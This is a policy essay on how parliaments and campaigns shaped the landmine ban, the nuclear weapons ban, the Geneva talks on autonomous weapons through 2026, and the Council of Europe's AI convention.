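Austria drafted the landmine treaty, and the final talks opened in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States joined late and asked to keep the mines that guarded South Korea's border with the North, delay some of the treaty's duties for years, exempt the small mines that protect its anti-tank mines, and be able to withdraw in wartime. The other governments refused to rewrite the ban to meet these requests. Under a consensus rule, they would have had to accept some of them or end the talks without a treaty.

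The Oslo conference adopted the text on 18 September, 122 countries signed it that December, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999. Members must immediately stop using, making and transferring antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land, though many have obtained extensions for clearance. Members report on their own progress, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines publishes an annual check based on public information. The campaign says this is not a formal inspection regime.

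Axworthy and the campaign did more to bring about the landmine treaty than any parliament. Leahy and the Belgian senators helped by showing that governments could restrict mines before everyone else agreed to. But Leahy could not get the United States to join. In 1997 about 60 senators backed his bill to end new American deployments of antipersonnel mines, which was a majority but several votes short of the two-thirds needed to approve a treaty.

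### What changed after 1999

The landmine treaty had 166 members at its peak and now has 162, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined. Most of the figures on the treaty's effects come from the campaign that fought for it, of which Human Rights Watch is a founding member. The campaign reports bad results as well as good ones, but it is not neutral about what caused them.

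The mine ban treaty's clearest effect is on stockpiles. Ninety-four members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, though a press release from the treaty's secretariat gives a total of 53 million (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2026). Most of these governments would probably have kept at least some of their mines without a legal deadline. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines by many years and still have stocks.

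Production has also fallen. More than 50 states once made antipersonnel mines, and by 2025 as many as 40 had stopped, including 36 treaty members and four states that had not joined (Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States). The number of states that make mines or keep the option open then rose from 12 to 15 in a year, mainly because states withdrew from the treaty. Human Rights Watch lists India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea as apparently active producers or developers.

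The treaty's effect on trade is harder to determine. Open exports of antipersonnel mines had largely stopped by the late 1990s, but national moratoria such as Leahy's came before the treaty. The American moratorium held for 32 years, until President Joe Biden's administration announced in November 2024 that it was sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which was a member of the treaty and had no right to accept them. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines says Iran has also recently advertised mines for export.

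Recorded casualties fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013. The decline cannot be credited to the treaty alone, because several long wars ended in that period and donors were paying for clearance. By 2025 the figure had risen to 19 a day, or 6,929 for the year, the highest total since 2020. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) attributes the latest increase to new mines, especially in Myanmar, and to Syrians returning to contaminated land.

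These totals are a poor measure of whether members obey the ban. They include victims of unexploded shells and bombs, which the treaty does not cover. Myanmar and Syria, neither of which is a member, had half of the casualties in 2025. Armed groups, which cannot join the treaty, also make their own mines, and in 2024 these improvised devices caused more casualties (2,077) than factory-made antipersonnel mines (1,540). But casualties from factory-made mines had tripled since 2020, which suggests that the ban is becoming somewhat less effective at restraining governments too.

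### Five parliaments vote to leave

No member had left the Mine Ban Treaty before 2025. On 18 March that year, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal because of the threat from Russia, and Finland's government followed two weeks later. All five parliaments approved withdrawal by large majorities.

| Country | Vote in 2025 | Withdrawal took effect |
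|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 66 to 14, 16 April | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 107 to 0, 8 May | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 81 in favour, 4 June | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 157 to 18, 19 June | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 413 to 15 in the lower house, 25 June; 84 to 1 in the Senate, 17 July | 20 February 2026 |

The Latvian opponents came from two parties, For Stability and Latvia First, according to The Baltic Times' *Saeima supports Latvia's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025). In Lithuania, several members who had criticised the plan were in the chamber but did not vote, according to LRT's *Lithuanian parliament votes overwhelmingly to leave landmine ban treaty* (2025). In Poland, two government ministers were among the 15 who voted no, the English-language news site Notes from Poland (2025) reported. Only one Polish senator opposed withdrawal, according to Polskie Radio's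 *Senators vote to withdraw Poland from anti-landmine treaty* (2025).

The governments gave similar reasons for withdrawing. The chair of the Latvian parliament's foreign affairs committee wanted the armed forces to have "room for manoeuvre", according to the Saeima's *Latvia to withdraw from Ottawa Convention* (2025). The Baltic Times' *Estonia to withdraw from anti-personnel mines convention* reports that the memorandum to the Estonian bill cited much worse regional security since Estonia joined. Estonia (2025) told the other members that leaving was a "limited and proportionate response".

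Poland was the most direct, objecting in its formal notice, published as the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), to a "military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". The United Nations document also quotes the treaty's rule that a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. The rule was meant to keep members in when they would most want to leave, but it also gave Russia's neighbours a reason to withdraw before a war began.

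Their armed forces had not always supported leaving the treaty. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces advised against it, and their commander said that there were "far more efficient and modern weapon systems". Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee that December that his forces had no current need for the country to leave. In 2022 the Finnish Defence Forces did not consider antipersonnel mines a critical capability. The governments may have learned more from the war in Ukraine since then, or wanted to act together. In Finland, at least, the military supported leaving by 2025.

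Finland shares a 1,340-kilometre land border with Russia, as Radio Canada International's *Finland’s lawmakers vote to leave land mine treaty; boosts defenses against Russia* notes, and most speakers in its parliament treated that as a decisive reason to leave the treaty. The record of the debate, Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 70/2025 rd* (2025), also contains some doubts. Veronika Honkasalo of the Left Alliance complained that the foreign affairs committee had held only three expert hearings, mostly with military specialists. Her colleague Timo Furuholm asked why a country that had just joined NATO needed such an old weapon. Mikko Savola of the Centre Party answered that the army would lay mines only in wartime and record where each one was, so it could remove them later.

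The same debate shows that some of the stigma remains. Minja Koskela, also of the Left Alliance, quoted a warning from the defence committee, which nevertheless supported withdrawal, that companies making mines could damage their reputation and lose sales of other products in countries that disapprove. Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines, after destroying just over a million when it joined the treaty, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, The National reports.

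Ukraine is still a member of the Mine Ban Treaty and cannot lawfully leave during the war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which its terms do not allow. According to Human Rights Watch, Ukraine has since acquired, made and used new antipersonnel mines, including types that drones can drop. Russia, which never joined, has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022.

The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls these withdrawals the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. But they are not a general collapse, since Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in. Lebanon joined in the middle of a conflict, so the treaty can still attract a country with a plausible military use for mines.

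### The nuclear ban treaty

Supporters of a nuclear ban copied much of this method. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva had not produced a treaty since the test-ban talks of 1996. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people and the environment, which moved the discussion away from deterrence. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to open negotiations in 2017. Most of the nuclear-armed states voted against this or abstained, but none could veto it.

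The United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons to Hold Third* summarises the treaty's terms. Members may not develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or allow another country to station them on their territory. They must also help victims of past use and testing. A United Nations conference adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017, and it entered into force on 22 January 2021.

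A nuclear-armed state can join the treaty before it has disarmed. It must take its weapons off operational status at once and, within 60 days of becoming bound, submit a plan for the "verified and irreversible elimination" of its programme, according to the text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). The state would then negotiate that plan with an international authority that the members designate. The treaty leaves most verification details to that stage, so a government would have to commit before it knew exactly how its rivals' compliance would be checked. Countries without nuclear weapons give up nothing under this arrangement, which is one reason they could finish the text in a few weeks of talks.

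### The Dutch motions

The Dutch parliament is the clearest test of what a motion can do, because the Netherlands had strong reasons to stay away from the nuclear ban talks. It belongs to NATO, whose strategy relies on nuclear deterrence, and it is widely believed to host American nuclear bombs at Volkel air base. The government does not confirm this, though former prime minister Ruud Lubbers did in 2013.

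A Dutch citizens' initiative with 40,000 signatures can put a subject on the lower house's agenda. The peace organisation PAX, with the Dutch Red Cross and ASN Bank, collected more than 45,000 signatures for a national ban on nuclear weapons, and the house debated it on 28 April 2016. The house did not impose a national ban, but in May it adopted motions that, among other things, asked the government to work to start international negotiations on a ban treaty, which the government had considered premature.

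That October a UN committee voted on whether to open the negotiations. The United States had written to its NATO allies urging them to vote no and to stay away from any negotiations that followed. The Netherlands abstained, and the other allies voted no. In 2017 the Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend the negotiations.

The Dutch decision to attend the nuclear ban negotiations is hard to explain without parliament's motions. The other NATO allies faced the same American pressure and had the same alliance commitments, and none of them attended. Dutch officials also cited parliament's wishes when explaining why they took part. The comparison is imperfect because the foreign minister, Bert Koenders, belonged to the Labour Party, which supported parliament's request, so he may have needed less persuading than a minister from another party. Norway's parliament also called for a legally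 binding disarmament framework in April 2016, but in vaguer terms that stressed balanced and verifiable cuts by all sides. The Norwegian government voted against holding the negotiations and did not attend.

The Netherlands attended the conference but cast the only vote against the treaty, which was adopted on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining. The Dutch delegation objected that the text was incompatible with the country's NATO obligations, had inadequate verification provisions and could undermine the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. No Dutch government has since signed the 2017 treaty.

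The motion therefore led the government to join the negotiations but did not make it adopt their goal. In the stages used for the other cases, it completed the first and part of the second. The house had asked for negotiations, which many members could support while still wanting NATO's nuclear protection. The treaty forced a choice between a ban and that protection, so the government was not simply defying its parliament.

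### Members, observers and absentees

The treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories when its first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Another 46 countries attended as observers. The conference warned about artificial intelligence in nuclear command systems and asked the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine of those states stayed away.

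Some countries that depend on an ally's nuclear weapons also avoid the ban treaty. Japan did not attend the March 2025 meeting of the treaty's members, even as an observer, despite strong pressure at home after a group of Japanese atomic-bomb survivors won the Nobel Peace Prize, the Arms Control Association reported. At the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, governments rarely acknowledged the ban, and the final draft made only a few references to it, according to Inter Press Service (2026).

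### Do these treaties change what outsiders do?

American policy on landmines is the best evidence for the stigma argument. The United States refused to join the treaty in 1997, yet in 2022 the Biden administration promised that, outside the Korean Peninsula, it would not make, export or use antipersonnel mines or help anyone do what the treaty prohibits. A government would be unlikely to borrow limits from a treaty it had rejected unless that treaty had acquired some authority.

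But the policy did not last. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines took the United States off its list of producers in 2014, put it back in 2020 after President Donald Trump lifted the earlier restrictions, and removed it again in 2022. In 2024 Biden sent mines to Ukraine. Trump reversed the American limits again in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). Researchers have also found signs that American forces scattered mines in Iran in March 2026, though these were apparently anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty does not ban. The stigma against landmines seems to have given sympathetic officials a standard to adopt, but it did not stop their successors from abandoning it.

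Other countries outside the treaty have shown less restraint. India's army began receiving the first of 700,000 new Indian-made mines at the end of 2021, and Russia has developed types that rockets and drones can deliver. The stigma has more effect on companies that risk losing other customers. Singapore's only known producer, a government-linked company, said in 2015 that it had stopped making mines, although Singapore has not joined the treaty or promised never to make them again.

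Thirty-six members of the landmine treaty had once produced mines, and they destroyed millions of them. The critics' claim that such treaties bind only states with little to give up is therefore too strong for landmines, though it is closer to the truth if it means that states gave up mines when they did not expect to need them soon. Finland and Poland destroyed theirs when a Russian invasion seemed unlikely, then decided to buy more when it seemed possible. But to withdraw from the treaty, they had to go through their parliaments, wait six months and explain themselves to the other members, which is more than a government outside the treaty has to do.

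For nuclear weapons, the critics have the better case so far. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty, and there is no good evidence that any of them has cut its arsenal or changed its plans because of it. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reported that more than 12,000 warheads remain and that the total is likely to grow. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The ban did not cause New START to expire, but it has not replaced its limits.

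Campaigners point instead to the victims of nuclear tests. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, told reporters at the review conference that the conference had already influenced two of the absent powers. Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its test veterans the week before, and France had just extended compensation to more victims. WPXI gives no evidence from either government that the conference prompted these measures, though the timing is suggestive and the treaty does give victims a forum. Veterans and victims had also campaigned for decades before the treaty existed. Both measures deal with past tests and don't require either government to give up any warheads.

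The difference between the two treaties probably has more to do with the weapons than with the campaigns. An army without anti-personnel mines can slow an attack with artillery, drones or anti-tank mines, as the Latvian commander pointed out. Nuclear-armed governments believe they have no substitute for nuclear deterrence, so they can put up with a good deal of disapproval. The nuclear ban has also been in force for only five years, which is a short time to judge a treaty that aims to change attitudes. The landmine ban had been in force for 15 years before the United States first came off the list of producers, even though many generals were already prepared to do without the weapon.

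## Autonomous weapons: parliamentary resolutions and thirteen years of talks in Geneva

Several parliaments have asked for a ban on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decides by consensus and failed to produce a landmine ban in 1996, began discussing these weapons in 2013. In November 2026 the convention's 128 members agreed to spend two more years on an "instrument", the diplomats' word for an agreed text that may or may not be binding.

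### What parliaments asked for

The European Parliament first called for a ban on autonomous weapons in February 2014, in a resolution on armed drones that passed by 534 votes to 49. On 12 September 2018 it adopted a resolution devoted to the subject, by 566 votes to 47 with 73 abstentions. Parliament asked the EU's foreign policy chief and the national governments to agree on a common position before that November's meeting in Geneva, and to work towards talks on a binding treaty. The treaty would prohibit weapons that lack meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets. The resolution stated that EU forces had no such weapons, and it exempted systems that shoot down incoming missiles, so MEPs could vote for it without asking any European army to give something up.

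In July 2018 Belgium's Chamber of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution asking the government to support an international ban on autonomous weapons and to ensure that Belgian forces never used them.

Later endorsements were less direct. In January 2021 the European Parliament repeated its call in a broad resolution on artificial intelligence, which passed by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. It also covered mass surveillance, health care and the courts, so the smaller majority is poor evidence that support for a weapons ban had fallen. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the British government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons so that it could take a fuller part in the international talks, but the government declined. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, to which most of the world's parliaments belong, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in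 March 2024.

### What their governments did

EU governments did not take up the Parliament's request in 2018. Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed talks on a binding treaty in August, a month before the Parliament voted, so the vote cannot explain Austria's position. France and Germany preferred a political declaration without legal force. In 2020 Human Rights Watch counted 30 states that wanted a ban, and Austria was the only EU member among them. Belgium was not on the list, two years after its own parliament's vote.

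By 2026 the European positions had changed. France, Germany, Italy and Ireland were among at least 50 countries asking for a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Belgium had become one of the more active governments. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that in March the Belgian delegation warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree". In November Belgium co-sponsored a proposal for treaty negotiations.

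These positions are close to what the two parliaments had requested, but they came eight years later. By then, drones had transformed the war in Ukraine, and the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross had started campaigning for a treaty. Without internal records like those on Pell's weather resolution, it is hard to tell whether the 2018 votes made any difference.

The European Parliament had a clearer effect through legislation. The 2021 law that created the European Defence Fund, worth about €8 billion over seven years, bars grants for developing lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes on people. Parliament passed the law jointly with member states' governments. The ban applies only to the fund, so member states can still develop such weapons with their own money.

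### From expert meetings to a draft text

The convention's members held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Any member can join the group, which decides by consensus. Klare (2018) reported in *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* that the United States and Russia prevented agreement on binding limits in August 2018.

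Campaigners hoped for a breakthrough at the December 2021 review conference because the members hold one only every five years. Many countries wanted a ban, but the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel were among those opposed, according to Kahn's *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* (2021). The members agreed only to keep talking, as Al Arabiya English's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) reported.

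In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly called for a treaty by 2026. A month later the convention's members told the expert group to draft "elements of an instrument" and report in 2026. Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that this would use up all the time Guterres had set for negotiating a treaty.

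Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In the Assembly's disarmament committee, 164 states voted in 2023 for a resolution that Austria introduced with 43 co-sponsors, according to the ICRC. Similar resolutions won 161 votes in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in October 2026. Support has hardly changed, but the request has become more specific. The first resolution stressed the urgent need to address these weapons, and the latest called on states to negotiate an instrument.

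In Geneva, Russia repeatedly used procedure to slow the convention's work. Members had to hold their 2024 annual meeting informally because Russia would accept the rules of procedure only with limits on observers (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The 2025 annual meeting followed a shortened format and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks.

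### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The expert group had only 30 days of formal meetings in three years. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" after each round. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. A weapon still meets this definition if a person set the type of target beforehand.

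The draft has two tiers. The first prohibits weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. This mostly repeats existing law, which forbids such weapons whether or not they are autonomous. The second tier adds more to existing law by regulating other autonomous weapons. Its measures include limits on what types of target a weapon can attack alone, over what area, for how long and how many times, and a provision for states to make sure they can deactivate it in time. But most of these measures are worded as what states "should" do, which is weaker than "must".

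The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening it. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The table compares the final report with the December draft to show the main losses. Its right-hand column draws on Human Rights Watch and on statements by Brazil, Ireland, Norway and the ICRC in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory debate held a week after the report was adopted.

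| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | No such prohibition |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | Reference removed |
| Changes to a mission | The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention | Requirement removed |
| Modified weapons | States should review them again for legality | Requirement removed |
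| Ethical considerations | Commanders should give them due regard | Reference removed |

The report kept a definition and a requirement for human control and judgement. The United Nations transcript of the final session records in den Bosch's interpretation of the definition. He said the test is what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. A system falls outside the definition if people have chosen the specific group of targets. On this reading, a drone that soldiers send against three tanks they have just spotted would fall outside the definition, while a drone they send to find and destroy any tank in a valley would fall within it.

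Türkiye joined the consensus but said that the report created no new legal obligations and should not become the basis for a binding treaty. The states had therefore agreed on the wording of elements for an instrument that some of them did not want to be binding.

### The conference of November 2026

Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) went into the review conference with a proposal to negotiate a binding instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. The ICRC and campaign groups wanted the negotiations finished within a year.

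Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. That is more than the 76 states that had said by September they were ready to open negotiations, but fewer than the 163 that had voted for the General Assembly resolution a month earlier, partly because a state could vote for "an instrument" in New York and still prefer a non-binding one. Human Rights Watch reported that 70 of the 76 were members of the convention, a majority of its 128 members.

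Russia was the most openly opposed to new restrictions. At the preparatory meeting in September, its delegate said that existing law fully applied to these weapons and that there was no convincing case for adding to it. He argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war and that each state should decide how to exercise human control.

The United States was more positive about the talks, but not about a treaty. In September its delegation praised the expert report and asked for a mandate of several years, with more meetings and specialist subgroups. In November it proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). The technical work it described needs time, but five years is long enough for armies to buy and deploy the weapons in the meantime.

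Israel said in September that the experts' work did not settle the legal nature of any future text, and in November it opposed the call for binding rules. India wanted to continue deliberations and avoid stigmatising the technology. China said it supported developing rules and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. Press reports name the United States, Russia and Israel, but not China, as the main opponents. This omission is weak evidence that China would join a treaty, because under a consensus rule a state that opposes a treaty can stay quiet while others block it.

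The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. IBTimes UK reported that no other state supported the demand. Russian objections led to the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to the Greek technology site Infocom, and the members never formally reviewed the convention, as they had met to do.

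Negotiators spent much of the last night on a few words and finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that some delegations refused to accept the verb "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The members settled on a verb that English-language reports give as "elaborate" or "develop".

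### How much the new mandate commits states to

The expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028. It is meant to develop an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it is to recommend either a binding protocol to the convention or some other legal form, A News reported.

The 2021 mandate (United Nations, 2022) already told the experts to "elaborate" something, but what they are asked to elaborate has since changed.

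| Year of decision | Task | Legal status of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss questions about the technology | None intended |
| 2016 | Build on the informal meetings in a formal group | Open |
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | Open |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" | Expressly left open |
| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument by 2028 | Open, with a recommendation due in 2028 |

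Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement". She said the path to a binding agreement was "still open", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Thöni agreed. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told reporters that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse.

Campaigners saw the extension of the talks as another postponement. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said it put the problem off for two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

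The convention's history suggests that the dispute over the word "negotiate" mattered less than the delegates' long night implies. In 2002 the members agreed to negotiate an instrument on unexploded shells and bombs without fixing its legal status, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol on terms the great powers could accept. In 2007 they agreed to negotiate on cluster munitions, but they gave up four years later because they could not agree on how far to restrict the weapons.

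Nakamitsu is therefore right that a treaty remains possible, but the campaigners' estimate of its likelihood is more accurate. The mandate sets a subject and a deadline but not the text's legal status, so it only partly completes the third of the six stages. Any member can still block the text in 2028, or accept it but refuse to make it binding. Neither the United States nor Russia gave any sign in November that it would change its position.

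### Routes around the consensus rule

The expert group will continue its work whatever else supporters do, and some supporters hope for a result that mixes binding and non-binding measures. Switzerland has said it could accept an instrument with both binding parts and political commitments. Norway wants binding rules but would let negotiators produce practical guidelines alongside them. A mixed text might win American support, although the United States could then press to move the important limits into the non-binding part.

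In September Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, which lets any member propose a new protocol. If a majority agrees, the UN must convene a conference to consider it. A majority is 65 members, and 70 had already said they were ready to negotiate. Some of those 70 might not support this route, and it might not help much, because Article 8 calls for the full participation of the states at the conference and members have adopted their protocols by consensus.

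Supporters could also negotiate outside the convention. Before the November conference, Stop Killer Robots named the General Assembly as a possible place to start negotiations, as happened with the nuclear ban. A group of willing governments could instead hold its own conference, as Canada and its partners did for landmines. If all of the roughly 100 supporters attended, they could outvote almost any opponents who came and adopt a strict text.

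Many governments hesitate because the military powers would probably not join a treaty. Singapore warned that a treaty without the states best able to build these weapons would hardly be effective. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but opposes moving the talks elsewhere because it fears separate forums would deepen divisions. Russia, which has a veto in the present forum, calls other forums counterproductive.

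Brazil still considers the convention the best path, but its delegation said in September that a binding protocol could not be "indefinitely postponed". A failure in 2028 would strengthen the case for moving the negotiations elsewhere. But the landmine treaty is an uncertain guide, because many generals in the 1990s already thought they could manage without mines, whereas armies are now investing heavily in autonomy.

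### Why autonomy is hard to verify

Limits on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than limits on battleships, which naval attachés could count in the 1920s, or on underground explosions, which seismologists could at least detect. An autonomous drone can look exactly like one that a person flies, and both may carry the same camera, processor, radio and explosive. The same drone may have one mode in which an operator chooses the target from the pictures it sends and another in which its software chooses. An inspector who examined the drone in a warehouse would have to know what every version of the software could do, and the owner could install a different version the next day.

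The definition agreed in September makes part of this problem easier because it depends on what a weapon can do. An inspector would not have to prove that an army had used the weapon autonomously or meant to. But the inspector would still need the software, and probably a way to test it in realistic conditions. Governments guard this information because it could show an enemy how to deceive the weapon. Türkiye said that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data.

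Evidence from the battlefield may not settle the question either, because the crater from an autonomous strike looks like one from a piloted strike, and the explosion may destroy the drone's records. Outsiders already disagree about whether autonomous weapons are in use. Activists told the Los Angeles Times that drones able to strike on their own had been deployed in some instances. IBTimes UK, citing the German news agency DPA, reported that experts said there was no evidence yet that fully autonomous lethal weapons were in use.

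A rule requiring human judgement is even harder to check. A log may show the same entry for an operator who studies a target for ten minutes before approving it and one who approves every suggestion within a second. The December draft asked states to guard against "automation bias", people's tendency to accept what a machine suggests. A government can train its soldiers to resist this, but a foreign inspector would struggle to measure whether the training worked.

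Partial checks are possible. States could keep secure records of who approved each attack and what the software did, and open them to investigators after a suspected violation. Brazil and Ireland regretted that the final report dropped the requirement for traceability, which would have supported such records. The December draft asked states to investigate incidents themselves and provided for no international inspectors. A treaty could instead limit what outsiders can observe, such as a drone's range or how long it can stay in the air. Few armies would accept such limits, because they would also restrict piloted drones.

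Even a system that fully verified governments' compliance would miss some users of autonomous weapons. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, told KPBS that individuals and criminal groups could buy or even build some of these weapons.

Supporters can answer that many laws of war have no inspectors. The convention's own 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons provides for none, and states have largely respected it. But doctors can examine a soldier blinded by a laser, whereas the survivors of a drone strike may have no way to find out whether a person or a program chose the target.

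## The Council of Europe's AI convention: a parliamentary request that produced a treaty

In 2020, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, asked for an international treaty on AI. The Council later wrote the first such treaty in about two years of negotiations, while the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons dragged on. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024 but had not entered into force by late October 2026, and it places few limits on the great powers' AI companies and armed forces.

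The Council of Europe has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. It is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights, but it has also written treaties on cybercrime and data protection that countries on other continents have joined. Its Parliamentary Assembly is made up of legislators from national parliaments, who cannot make a treaty or order anyone to negotiate one. They send recommendations to the Committee of Ministers, where the member states' foreign ministers make the decisions.

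### Two recommendations and two replies

In *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017), the Parliamentary Assembly asked the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers for guidelines on AI. It wanted people to remain responsible for what AI systems do and to keep every machine under human control, so that they could withdraw any power they had given it. The Assembly did not ask for a treaty on AI. That October the Committee of Ministers (2017) agreed with the "general thrust" of the recommendation, but mostly listed work that its committees on bioethics and data protection were already doing.

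On 22 October 2020, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe recommended in *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2020) that the ministers support a legally binding instrument, possibly a convention, covering the whole life of an AI system and everyone involved in it. An Assembly resolution with the same title described what the instrument should contain, including democratic oversight of the largest AI companies. The vote was unanimous, according to the Assembly's notice, *Establishing a ‘legally binding instrument’ for democratic governance of AI*.

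By then the ministers had already started. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews, traces the process back to July 2019, when the ministers made AI a priority. In September 2019 they set up a preparatory committee to study whether a legal framework was feasible. The Assembly welcomed the committee's work in its recommendation, and two months later the committee came out in favour of a binding convention.

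At a meeting in Hamburg in May 2021, the ministers decided to prioritize a legal framework and aimed to open negotiations within a year. That July, the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe (2021) answered the Assembly's request for a treaty by quoting the Hamburg decision. The quoted passage mentions the preparatory committee's feasibility study but not the Assembly.

The Assembly therefore deserves little credit for starting the process. The ministers had not yet chosen between a binding treaty and guidelines when it voted, so its vote may have helped those who wanted a treaty. But the feasibility study explains the choice of a treaty at least as well, and most of the more than 200 participants in a 2021 consultation also favoured a binding one. The 2017 recommendation came before the ministers acted, but their reply gives no sign that it moved them towards a treaty.

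### Who pressed for the limits

The negotiating committee met ten times between April 2022 and March 2024. Each member state had one vote, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel took part without a vote, as did the Parliamentary Assembly. The talks started slowly because the EU was still writing its AI Act. Hoxtell found that European Commission officials deliberately held up the negotiations until November 2022, when EU governments gave them a mandate.

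The longest dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States wanted it to cover only AI that public bodies use, and Hoxtell reports that Canada, Japan and Britain supported its demand for flexibility. The Biden administration hoped to agree with other democracies on how governments should use AI, partly because of its rivalry with China. But it did not want to accept treaty obligations concerning companies while Congress was still debating what to do about them.

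Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported the American push in June 2023 to exclude companies from the treaty, and warned that this could make it worthless. By January 2024 the talks had reached a stalemate. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to the law firm Akin Gump's briefing *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). Only Britain is a member of the Council of Europe. The other four could not vote, but their threat mattered because the members wanted a treaty that reached beyond Europe.

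The European Commission was ready to oppose an exemption for companies, according to Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*. But Hoxtell found that the Commission and many EU governments, including France and Germany, cared more about attracting signatories than about strict terms. They had little to lose from a weak treaty, because the AI Act would apply to companies in the EU anyway.

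Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic legislator who attended the talks for the Assembly, described how the dispute ended. The draft of December 2023 still had an option covering public bodies and companies equally. A later proposal would have covered companies by default and let states opt out, which she could have accepted under strict conditions. In the last days, negotiators in a drafting group open only to potential parties agreed instead to let each state choose how to deal with companies. Ævarsdóttir (2024) complained in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the compromise reached the full committee too late for "meaningful analysis and debate".

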